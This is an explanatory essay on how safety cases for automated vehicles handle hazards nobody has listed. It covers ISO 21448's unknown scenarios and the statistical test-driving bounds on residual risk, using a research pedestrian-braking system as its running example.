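# How safety regimes argue that risk is acceptable when the list of failures is incomplete

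## What a safety case claims when its hazard list may be incomplete

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its readers must decide whether a train, a warship or a self-driving car may go into service. An influential definition from a British defence standard, quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, took its definition from the British standard.

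Almost every safety case starts from a list of what could go wrong. Engineers deal with each entry and argue that the system is then safe enough. But nobody can show that the list is complete, because the proof would have to rule out dangers nobody has thought of. Regulators and standards committees therefore accept arguments that whatever the engineers missed is rare or contained enough, and they usually add a duty to keep looking for hazards once the system is in use.

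### A pedestrian detector as the example

Some ordinary cars have a forward-facing camera and a program that looks for pedestrians in the picture. If the program finds one on a collision course, the car brakes by itself. US rules will require this feature on new passenger cars. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the road safety regulator proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected.

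*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the detector in SMIRK, a research version of such a system. SMIRK runs only on simulated country roads. A radar reports any object less than four seconds from collision, and a neural network (a program that learned from example images) checks the camera image for a pedestrian there.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The SMIRK team identified two in a workshop: the system may miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it may brake when it should not, which the team calls ghost braking. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A missed pedestrian is very likely to die, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team turned these judgements into numerical targets. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss at most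 7% of pedestrians. It has further chances to detect a pedestrian it misses because the camera delivers ten pictures a second. Under a separate target, in 99% of five-picture sequences the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one picture.

Each hazard has several possible causes. A failure catalogue lists the ways engineers know or expect a component to fail. For this detector, the catalogue includes low sun, dirt on the lens and a person half hidden by a parked van. The hazard log is the running record of the hazards themselves, with their assessed risk, the measures against them and their status. According to the glossary in the *System Safety Handbook* of the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2000), an entry stays open until management has reviewed the measures and accepted the remaining risk.

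Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides, leave the definition at that. The handbook's chapter on operational risk, also from the FAA (2000), takes it apart. Total risk there is the sum of identified and unidentified risk, and residual risk is the identified risk that somebody has decided to accept plus all of the unidentified risk. As a formula:

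$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n + u$

Here each $r$ is the risk that remains from one logged hazard after its controls are applied, and $u$ is the risk from everything not in the log. The sum counts each accident once, under one hazard. The person crossing the road bears all of $R$, including $u$.

### Three claims, one of which no list can prove

Safety cases differ in layout, but the usual argument consists of three claims. The control claim is that the measures work against the hazards in the log. The search claim is that the engineers looked for hazards well enough. The acceptance claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable.

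The control claim is ordinary engineering, and the car industry has tended to rely on it most. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the practice under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Manufacturers identify hazards, reduce each one until it poses no unreasonable risk, and then deem the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. In terms of the formula, the manufacturer checks each $r$ separately but does not check their sum or $u$.

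The search claim can be a completeness claim, that the log contains every hazard, or a weaker sufficiency claim, that the engineers have found and controlled enough hazards for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Listing hazards cannot establish completeness, because a log with 200 entries would look the same if there were a 201st hazard. A long search that finds nothing new is some evidence that few hazards remain, but the strength of that evidence depends on who searched and where they looked.

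Logic can sometimes make a hazard list complete for a particular decision. The SMIRK requirement is that the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The braking decision can therefore go wrong in only two ways, by leaving out needed braking or adding unneeded braking, and the team's two hazards cover both. They don't cover harm that arises outside the braking decision, such as a driver paying less attention because the car will brake anyway. The list of causes also remains incomplete, because nobody can list every way the system could fail to detect a pedestrian.

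Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, found that automatic braking can fail when a pedestrian wears reflective strips, which few people would guess. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, and varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a person. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the mannequin in this outfit, though both had slowed in some of the runs where it wore plain black. The Subaru stopped in every run but one. The cause is unclear, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline. Three cars are a small sample, but the motoring association AAA later tested four with the high-visibility clothing that roadside helpers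 wear. The results, summarised in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Neither experiment shows whether the manufacturers already had reflective clothing on a hazard list, and that uncertainty is typical. In *Reducing Unknown Risk*, Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature on chemical plants, where major accidents often fail to match the scenarios the company had foreseen. They conclude that safety managers can never finish identifying hazards, partly because new scenarios arise as plants age and technology changes. But they don't think this excuses carelessness, and they object that companies often treat a risk as wholly unknown, and therefore beyond action, when it is partly known because a similar plant has already had the accident or because analysts have studied single failures but not combinations of them.

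Official wording has wavered between the two forms of the claim. The FAA handbook warns that the rest of the process does not work until the analysts have identified all hazards, and a page later concedes that some risk is not identifiable. ISO 26262 moved from one to the other. Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, quote an older definition of the safety case as an argument that the safety requirements "are complete and satisfied by evidence". The 2018 edition drops "complete" and asks for an argument that the developer has achieved functional safety. (Requirements are not hazards, but nobody writes a requirement against a hazard they have not thought of.)

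One way to support a sufficiency claim is to estimate how many problems remain undiscovered. In the SMIRK project, several reviewers inspected the requirements document independently, and the team made this estimate from the overlap between their findings. The technique is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are common to both. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of the total, which makes 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. It fails for problems that neither reviewer could have recognised, because those problems cannot appear in the overlap.

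An objection of this sort is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim in the safety case might be false or inadequately supported. For example, "None of the reviewers knew how the network responds to reflective clothing" is a defeater for the search claim. Writing defeaters into the case, and answering them or admitting that no answer exists, gives a sceptical reader something to check. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers, has a chapter on this kind of dialectic argument. Listing defeaters does not guarantee completeness either, because that list may also have gaps.

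The acceptance claim therefore has to cover hazards that nobody has named. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer may cause at most one serious collision per ten million hours of driving, and that after all controls, missed pedestrians account for 0.4 collisions over those hours and ghost braking for 0.3. The safety case then needs a reason to believe that all the unnamed hazards together add no more than 0.3. The hazard log cannot provide that reason, because every entry is about one of the $r$ terms.

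### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The limit in that calculation is an acceptance criterion, the level or condition of risk that counts as acceptable. Haugen and Rausand point out that the Norwegian standard for risk assessment requires the criterion to be set before the analysis, which at least stops people from choosing one to fit their result. Four principles for choosing it come up often.

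As low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, means reducing a risk until further reduction is not worth the effort or expense. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) says this lets an employer weigh a risk against trouble, time and money. Suppose fitting an infrared camera to 100,000 cars would cost 500 kroner per car, or 50 million kroner in all. The Norwegian transport industry values a prevented death at about 25 million kroner, so on a plain cost comparison the camera is worth fitting if it is expected to save at least two lives. ALARP also has an upper limit, above which the developer must reduce the risk regardless of such comparisons.

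GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", is a rule for French rail and similar transport systems. It requires a new system's total risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. By analogy, the rule would allow a new version of the pedestrian detector to miss some people the old version detected, as long as the total harm did not rise.

A positive risk balance means that the automated system does less harm overall than human drivers do. Total harm can fall even if some people get no benefit or are worse off. Earlier research that Kidd and Spivey cite found that pedestrian braking cuts police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but it found no benefit on unlit roads at night, where the risk of a pedestrian's death is highest. Koopman and Widen add that a fair human baseline is hard to establish, and they doubt that a positive balance is enough by itself.

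Minimum endogenous mortality, a German principle, starts from the rate at which 5- to 15-year-olds die from technological causes (machines, transport, work, sport), which is the lowest of any age group. Haugen and Rausand put this rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000 per year, or ten deaths a year in a city of a million people.

These principles differ in how well they handle unlisted hazards. GAMAB, a positive risk balance and minimum endogenous mortality limit the total risk, so in principle they cover $u$, though somebody still has to estimate it. ALARP weighs safety measures one at a time and works best when the hazard has been identified, because otherwise the benefit of a measure is a guess. Criteria about the hazard log itself are worse. One of Haugen and Rausand's examples, that no identified hazard may fall in the red zone of the risk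 matrix (a chart of probability against severity), is easier to meet if the developer searches less thoroughly for hazards.

### Four substitutes for a complete list

Four main arguments about $u$ recur across industries: a statistical bound on total risk, rigour of process, field feedback and containment by design. Cieslik and colleagues report that a United Nations working group on automated driving wants manufacturers to demonstrate a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture. The first three of these items correspond, in order, to the first three arguments.

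A statistical bound does not depend on the hazard list. The developer runs the system, counts accidents whatever their cause, and infers an upper limit on $R$. This requires enough driving, unchanged software, and a test that matches the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in use. If a test fleet hardly ever meets a road worker at night, its accident count would barely show the problem with reflective strips.

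The argument from rigour of process is that careful people using a demanding method leave few mistakes behind. SMIRK follows AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 items of evidence for a machine-learning component. Such work plausibly reduces $u$. But a full set of documents shows only that someone did the work, so to support the acceptance claim the developer would also have to show that systems built this way contain fewer undiscovered dangerous failures, and roughly how many fewer.

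Containment is an attempt to limit the harm from a failure without knowing its cause. SMIRK has a "safety cage", a second mechanism that rejects camera input unlike anything in the training data. The developer must show that the cage does not fail in the same circumstances as the detector, and that its response is safe. In SMIRK, the response helps against only one of the two hazards. It prevents ghost braking, but if the rejected image shows a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing, the car does not brake. SMIRK relies on the driver to contain that failure, which is not possible in a driverless car.

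Developers who rely on field feedback accept that the hazard list is incomplete and commit to correcting it. Engineers collect evidence from cars on the road and use it to update the hazard log, the design and the safety case, sometimes with thresholds that warn when a claim no longer holds (UL 4600's safety performance indicators). The developer has to show that it will notice surprises, trace their causes and correct them before they do much harm, and that the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Noticing may be the hardest part, because a driver who brakes in time for someone the camera missed has no accident to report, and the hazard log won't be updated unless the car records the miss.

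## ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous scenarios

The cars that drove on towards a mannequin in reflective strips may have had cameras that worked as built and programs that ran as written. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because it is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers specified. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448 to cover dangers that remain when nothing has failed.

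The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because the function itself is inadequate. ISO calls such an inadequacy a functional insufficiency. It may be an insufficiency of specification, as when a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. It may also be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor with too short a range. ISO says these problems are especially relevant to functions that use machine learning. The standard does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse of the system.

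The standard carries some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, report that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. They also report that, under the German rules for autonomous vehicles, a safety assessment counts as state of the art if it complies with the standard.

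### From a triggering condition to harm

One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend. It activates a performance insufficiency, here a classifier that is not accurate enough. The resulting hazardous behaviour is hard braking when the road ahead is clear, which creates the hazard of a rear-end collision. Harm occurs only if another car is close behind and its driver fails to react in time.

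Drivers can contribute to this chain at two points. A driver who switches on a highway feature in a city, where it misses a stop sign, has created a triggering condition. If a driver falls asleep while supervising the car, they can no longer correct its error, though they did not cause it.

In the crosswalk tests, the reflective strips were the triggering condition and the weak pedestrian detection was the performance insufficiency. Any developer would have logged the hazard itself, a failure to brake for a pedestrian.

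### The four scenario areas

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a description of how a traffic situation develops over time, including the road, the weather and the other road users. ISO sorts scenarios by whether they make the system behave hazardously and whether anyone has identified them. For a pedestrian detector, the four areas might contain the following:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | A person half hidden by a parked van, whom the detector missed in testing | A person in reflective strips, before anyone had tried them |
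| **Not hazardous** | An adult in plain clothes at noon, whom the detector found in testing | A person carrying a ladder, whom nobody has tried but the detector would find |

When a test reveals a hazardous scenario, that scenario moves from unknown to known, and a successful repair then makes it non-hazardous. Which scenarios count as known depends on the organization. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that each manufacturer or test body may have its own database of scenarios, so one company may routinely test a scenario that another doesn't know about.

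The diagram of the four areas can mislead because the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. A developer might discover a thousand dangerous scenarios that almost never occur and reduce the risk very little, while one common scenario that was overlooked could account for most of the accidents.

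Under the preliminary version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), developers were to shrink the unknown hazardous area as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". Under the 2022 edition, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, they must reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios to an acceptable level. Demonstrating that result is much harder than demonstrating sufficient effort.

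### Clauses 6 to 10: the scenarios somebody has thought of

Developers start from a specification of the function (clause 5) and identify its hazards under clause 6. If a hazard couldn't hurt anyone, or the people involved could generally control it, the developers document the evidence and drop the hazard. For the rest, they set acceptance criteria using principles such as GAMAB or a positive risk balance.

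Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example for unintended emergency braking. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the system may brake wrongly at most once per 2 million kilometres. The criterion is strict in that most wrong braking does not end in a crash, but lenient in that it compares the new danger with all rear-end collisions by human drivers, some of which the system cannot prevent.

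*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* goes further on coverage. 

A 2026 paper on AI-based automation features recommends giving every hazard its own criterion and test target, even hazards that ISO 26262 would leave to ordinary quality management.

Under clause 7, developers search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, drawing on expert knowledge, structured analysis and accident records. They may move on to testing if the estimated risk is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario exposes particular road users to unreasonable risk. The second condition stops a manufacturer from using a low average risk to excuse a known danger to a particular group, such as road workers in reflective clothing, but it protects them only after somebody has discovered the danger.

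If the risk is too high, developers can follow clause 8 and improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or guard against misuse. In one example from the 2019 version, a large object sticking out of the trunk might hit something during automatic parking, so the system is allowed to park the car only when the trunk is closed. After any change, the developers update the specification and repeat the analysis.

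Under clause 9, developers define a test strategy. They choose their methods, justify the effort and set validation targets, which are measurable results that support the claim that a criterion is met. A typical target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Under clause 10, they test the known scenarios, first on the sensors, the planning software and the actuators, and then on the whole system. The risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable if their probability meets the validation targets.

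### Clause 11: the scenarios nobody has thought of

The clause on unknown scenarios in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is about two pages long, starting on page 50, according to the table of contents. Its objective, quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from such scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", but gives no figure for "sufficient". It also requires the tests as a whole to cover the possible scenarios representatively.

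Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk. They include long-term fleet testing, exploration on real roads, and varying the details of a scenario systematically or at random. A companion standard on scenario-based testing, ISO 34502 (2022), has an annex on constrained random testing, a way to find unknown critical scenarios.

Some of these methods are better at finding dangerous scenarios, and others at measuring how much risk remains. Simulations that vary walking speed, clothing and street lighting may reveal that reflective strips make the detector fail. But a 2% collision rate in simulation does not give the accident rate on the road unless the simulated runs match the operational profile. A long test on ordinary roads measures the accident rate more directly, though the distance required grows as the tolerable rate falls. Betschinske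 and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing this distance and concluded that all ten had substantial gaps or shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

Even a good road test is limited by the hazards identified under clause 6, because ISO's definitions describe validation as assurance that the acceptance criteria "of the identified hazards" will be achieved. A count of every unintended braking includes those caused by unknown triggering conditions, but it misses any type of hazardous behaviour that nobody thought to count. This gap may be small for an emergency brake, because the braking decision can go wrong in only two ways. A driverless car can cause harm in many more ways. For example, it might stop gently and without a collision, but across the exit of a fire station.

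Clause 11 works best for addressing the unknown causes that contribute to each $r$ in the formula $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n + u$. It addresses $u$ only if the testers also notice and record harmful behaviour that is not on their list.

### Clauses 12 and 13: release and afterwards

Under clause 12, reviewers examine the evidence from all the earlier steps, and the developer presents an argument that the function is safe enough. This leads to a recommendation on release.

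Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, requires the developer to define a monitoring process before release and then use it to look for hazards and triggering conditions that the earlier analysis missed. The developer must also watch for changes that affect its assumptions, such as new traffic rules, and check whether its estimate of the residual risk was accurate. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how problems found in operation go back into the same process of analysis and modification.

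For more automated cars, the standard suggests onboard recorders that can save the moments when the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the car abandoned the trip and moved to a safer state. The recordings partly solve the problem of drivers whose quick reactions hide the system's mistakes. They help less with a pedestrian-braking feature, because the driver is already in control and braking for a pedestrian is not a takeover.

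### Loose definitions and few binding requirements

Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, examined whether a developer could build a quantitative safety argument from the text of the standard, and found problems in its definitions. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "hazardous behaviour", but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The diagrams suggest that functional insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour, which may then lead to a hazard. Defining the term this way would be circular, because the definitions of hazard and functional insufficiency already depend on it. The circularity also affects the definition of SOTIF, the standard's central objective.

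This fault is easy to repair. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A sensible engineer probably reads the terms this way already.

More seriously, Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 states binding requirements, marked by "shall", only in the objectives at the start of each clause, and these are abstract. The rest is guidance. They contrast this with ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the aerospace standards, which contain many more requirements. They also found that clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require a developer to quantify risk, so the developer may evaluate all of it qualitatively.

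ISO 21448 allows the acceptance criterion to be qualitative, which weakens clause 11 considerably. If the criterion is a rate, then meeting it "with sufficient confidence" is a statistical claim that an outsider can check. If it is qualitative, the same phrase may mean little more than that experienced people were satisfied. Allowing qualitative criteria has some merit, since a number based on thin data can look more certain than it is. But it also lets a developer comply with the standard without saying how much unknown risk it has accepted.

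Putze and colleagues also found mistakes in an annex that shows how to turn a criterion for harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. In simpler symbols, the annex's equation is:

$A = b \cdot p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdot p_3$

Here $A$ is the acceptable rate of harm, $b$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities that the situation allows harm, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe. Suppose the limit is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. Suppose also that a car is close behind in 1 of 10 cases of wrong braking, that its driver cannot avoid a collision in 1 of 5 of those cases, and that 1 in 20 collisions causes a serious injury. Then one wrong braking in 1,000 causes a serious injury, so the system is allowed to brake wrongly once per 100,000 kilometres. This rate is far easier to test than the injury rate.

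The first mistake is that the equation does not make each probability depend on all the earlier steps. The chance of a severe injury, for instance, depends on how the car braked as well as on whether the other driver lost control. The equation also leaves out other hazardous behaviours that lead to the same harm. And it treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the system under test. A car that takes highways more often will spend more time behind trucks and so encounter more falling loads.

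Putze and colleagues offer a corrected version that adds up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. Its main assumption, which they state openly, is that harm arises only through identified combinations. The correction therefore brings back the need for a complete list. The cruder equation has the advantage that a count of wrong braking includes every trigger, known or not. Splitting the risk into finer parts may reduce test driving, but it requires the developer to know more of the causes.

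### Can anyone generate the scenarios?

Developers who cannot drive far enough rely on artificial scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed the research on producing them, narrowing 892 articles to 159. They derived two requirements from the standard. The scenarios must cover foreseeable misuse and the conditions the system was designed for, and they must help reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. They concluded that scenarios from existing techniques did not meet these requirements.

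The techniques for generating scenarios have different weaknesses. Methods that reconstruct recorded traffic produce realistic scenarios but depend heavily on what the recordings contain. Optimisation methods, which adjust a scenario to make it as dangerous as possible, are good at finding failures but can get stuck near the first bad case and miss a worse one elsewhere. Combinational methods, which assemble scenarios from small building blocks, explore more widely but do not search specifically for dangerous cases. Experts can write scenarios for almost anything they can think of, but they miss what they don't think of and are too slow to write as many as are needed.

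None of the automated approaches covered everything that probably matters on real roads. The reviewers found that ordinary things were missing, such as gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a defective bulb in a traffic light. They identified these gaps from their own knowledge of roads, so there may be others that no expert would think of.

The review covers articles published before 2023, so newer tools may do better. Its coverage test is also stricter than clause 11, which requires representative coverage, not every possible scenario. The reviewers accept that full coverage of the real world is infeasible but think a limited operating domain can be covered. Their more lasting criticism is that the standard provides no measure of whether a set of scenarios is good enough, so even after running a million scenarios, a tester cannot say how much of the unknown area is left.

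### Does the specification have to be complete before release?

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, co-written by Philip Koopman, objects that ISO 21448 assumes the specification will be complete enough before release. Under the standard, developers repeatedly specify, analyse, modify and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. This makes sense if each round leaves fewer surprises. A lane-keeping feature for highways may well reach acceptable risk this way, but a driverless taxi in a city may not, because new kinds of vehicles, clothing and street layouts keep appearing.

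ISO 21448 does not assume literal completeness. Its definition of an insufficiency of specification refers to a specification that is "possibly incomplete", and a note adds that such an insufficiency may be unknown at a given point in the system's life. Clause 13 requires monitoring to find what the developers missed.

The reply answers only part of the objection, because the developer must still show before release that the unknown risk is acceptable. Suppose cars meet a certain triggering condition once in 10 million kilometres. A test of 1 million kilometres has roughly a one in ten chance of including it. In the first year after release, 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres would meet it about 150 times. Field monitoring is therefore very good at finding such a condition, but people outside the company are exposed to the danger in the meantime. Clause 13 can justify confidence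 that the developer will correct mistakes, but not a claim at release that few dangerous ones remain.

### The next edition and ISO/TS 5083

A second edition is in progress. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, an early stage. The scope in that entry is the same as in the 2022 edition, and the entry does not show whether the committee will make clause 11 more specific.

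ISO has also published a broader document for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). It applies to cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and to cars that don't need a person to take over within their operating limits (Level 4). According to its foreword, it replaces a 2020 technical report and adds objectives and requirements. It describes a safety case for the whole driving system and has sections on risk acceptance criteria, validation, field monitoring and changes after release. An annex covers AI, as does a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800.

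One of its example solutions, which is not a requirement, is validation through collision rates. This could help with unlisted hazards, but collision rates would not include the car that blocks the fire station. ISO marked the document for revision on 1 December 2025, about seven months after publication.

How much test driving is needed remains unsettled. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 which suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems, which the driver constantly supervises. They note that applying the usual Level 2 calculation to higher levels of automation gives a distance too long to drive. Keeping the Level 2 distance makes testing feasible, but a Level 3 car has no driver constantly watching for its mistakes, so the developer needs other evidence that unknown mistakes are rare.

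## Statistical bounds on failures nobody has listed

Testers can put a statistical bound on the total risk $R$ without a hazard list, because they count every injury whatever its cause. They would count an injury caused by reflective strips even if no engineer had ever thought of reflective strips. However, this method is difficult because it takes a lot of driving.

### The stopping rule

If failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of $A$ per hour, and we divide a test of $\tau$ hours into $n$ short slices, the chance of a failure in any one slice is about $A\tau/n$. The chance of no failure in the whole test is then about $(1 - A\tau/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-A\tau}$ as the slices get shorter.

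Betschinske and colleagues list the conditions for the Poisson model: two failures practically never coincide, one failure does not change the probability of another, and the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the amount of driving.

Now let $A$ be the highest acceptable rate. A system that fails at exactly this rate has a chance of $e^{-A\tau}$ of passing a failure-free test, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The tester picks a significance level $\alpha$, the largest tolerable chance of passing a system that is worse than acceptable, and solves for the length of the test:

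$\tau = -\ln(\alpha) / A$

For $\alpha$ = 5% (95% confidence), $-\ln(\alpha)$ is almost exactly 3, so to show that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, a developer has to run it for 3,000 hours without a failure.

The 95% means that a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because if a company builds only bad systems, every one that passes is bad.

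ISO 21448 gives this rule in an annex. Its example uses a confidence level of 67%, but the standard sets no minimum level. At 67%, a system just short of acceptable has a one in three chance of passing. Raising the confidence level to 99% would make the test about four times as long.

### From a harm rate to a behaviour rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that the limit is one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving ($10^{-8}$ per hour). To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this limit, the developer needs about 300 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred cars driving around the clock would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

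The way out in ISO 21448 is to count wrong braking instead, using the annex equation $A = b \cdot p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdot p_3$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the situation allows harm in 5% of cases, that nobody can control it in 10% of those, and that 10% of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. Then one wrong braking in 2,000 injures somebody seriously, and the tolerable rate of wrong braking is

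$b = 10^{-8} / (0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = 2 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour,

or once in 50,000 hours. The failure-free test shrinks to about 150,000 hours, which the same hundred cars could finish in about two months.

That saving comes entirely from the three probabilities, not from driving. If each of them is really twice as high, the test should have been eight times as long. Betschinske and colleagues rate this step favourably but note that it ignores how uncertain the individual probabilities are.

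The objections that Putze and colleagues raise to the equation also affect how long the test must be. In their example, a sheet of ice from a truck may hit an automated car because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. If each behaviour is allowed the entire injury limit, together they may cause twice the acceptable number of injuries. Splitting the limit evenly between them would lengthen the test to 300,000 hours, though both behaviours could be tested in the same hours. A feature that works only in traffic jams will be used behind a truck more often than ordinary traffic statistics suggest, so taking $p_1$ from those statistics would make the test too short.

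The shorter test, which counts wrong braking for 150,000 hours, also bounds only one term of the sum. Counting injuries for 300 million hours would bound all of $R$, including $u$.

### Allowing one failure

A single wrong braking fails the 150,000-hour test, so even a good system can fail by chance. A developer might prefer a longer test that tolerates one wrong braking. The chance of at most one is $e^{-b\tau}(1 + b\tau)$. This falls to 5% when $b\tau$ is about 4.74, so the test takes about 237,000 hours.

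The two tests protect the public equally, but the extra 87,000 hours make the developer less likely to fail with a system that is well within the limit. A system whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one.

The developer has to choose between them in advance. Suppose it plans for 150,000 hours, sees one wrong braking, and then extends the test to 237,000 hours and accepts one event. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. After a failure, the developer modifies the system if the failure was serious enough, then starts a new test.

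### How far the rule can reach

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied the rule to road deaths. Human-driven traffic in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

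That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing the injury rate takes far less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower.

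Fleets have grown since then. By December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven roughly 100 million miles with only riders on board, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the Trend Lines* (2025). By the stopping rule, 100 million miles without a death would give about 66% confidence that a fleet matches the human rate. A total of 275 million miles is no longer an absurd distance, but a company reaches it by carrying passengers, and the calculation was meant to inform the decision whether to allow that.

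The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. He thinks their conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the system nor its use changes. Another message, which Les quotes in the same thread, compares the problem with certifying airliners. The FAA can see afterwards that most types had few accidents, but at certification it has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones.

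Aviation is where the arithmetic becomes hopeless, because the usual objective for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Their formula for the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

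$t_0 / (t_0 + t)$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore one half. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

Somebody who already has strong grounds for trusting the software can claim higher reliability, but the claim then rests mostly on those grounds rather than on the test. In one of their examples, the goal is to show a median of a million hours to the next failure with a 1,000-hour test. The observer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

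To judge whether a good development process could supply those grounds, Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer again starts without an opinion, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a chance of about 8% that the eleventh system falls short. Few companies even know whether their earlier systems met the required reliability. This is a serious problem for the argument from rigour of process, at least where the acceptable risk is extremely small.

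Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, found the same limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. One test unit would take more than a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 units tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

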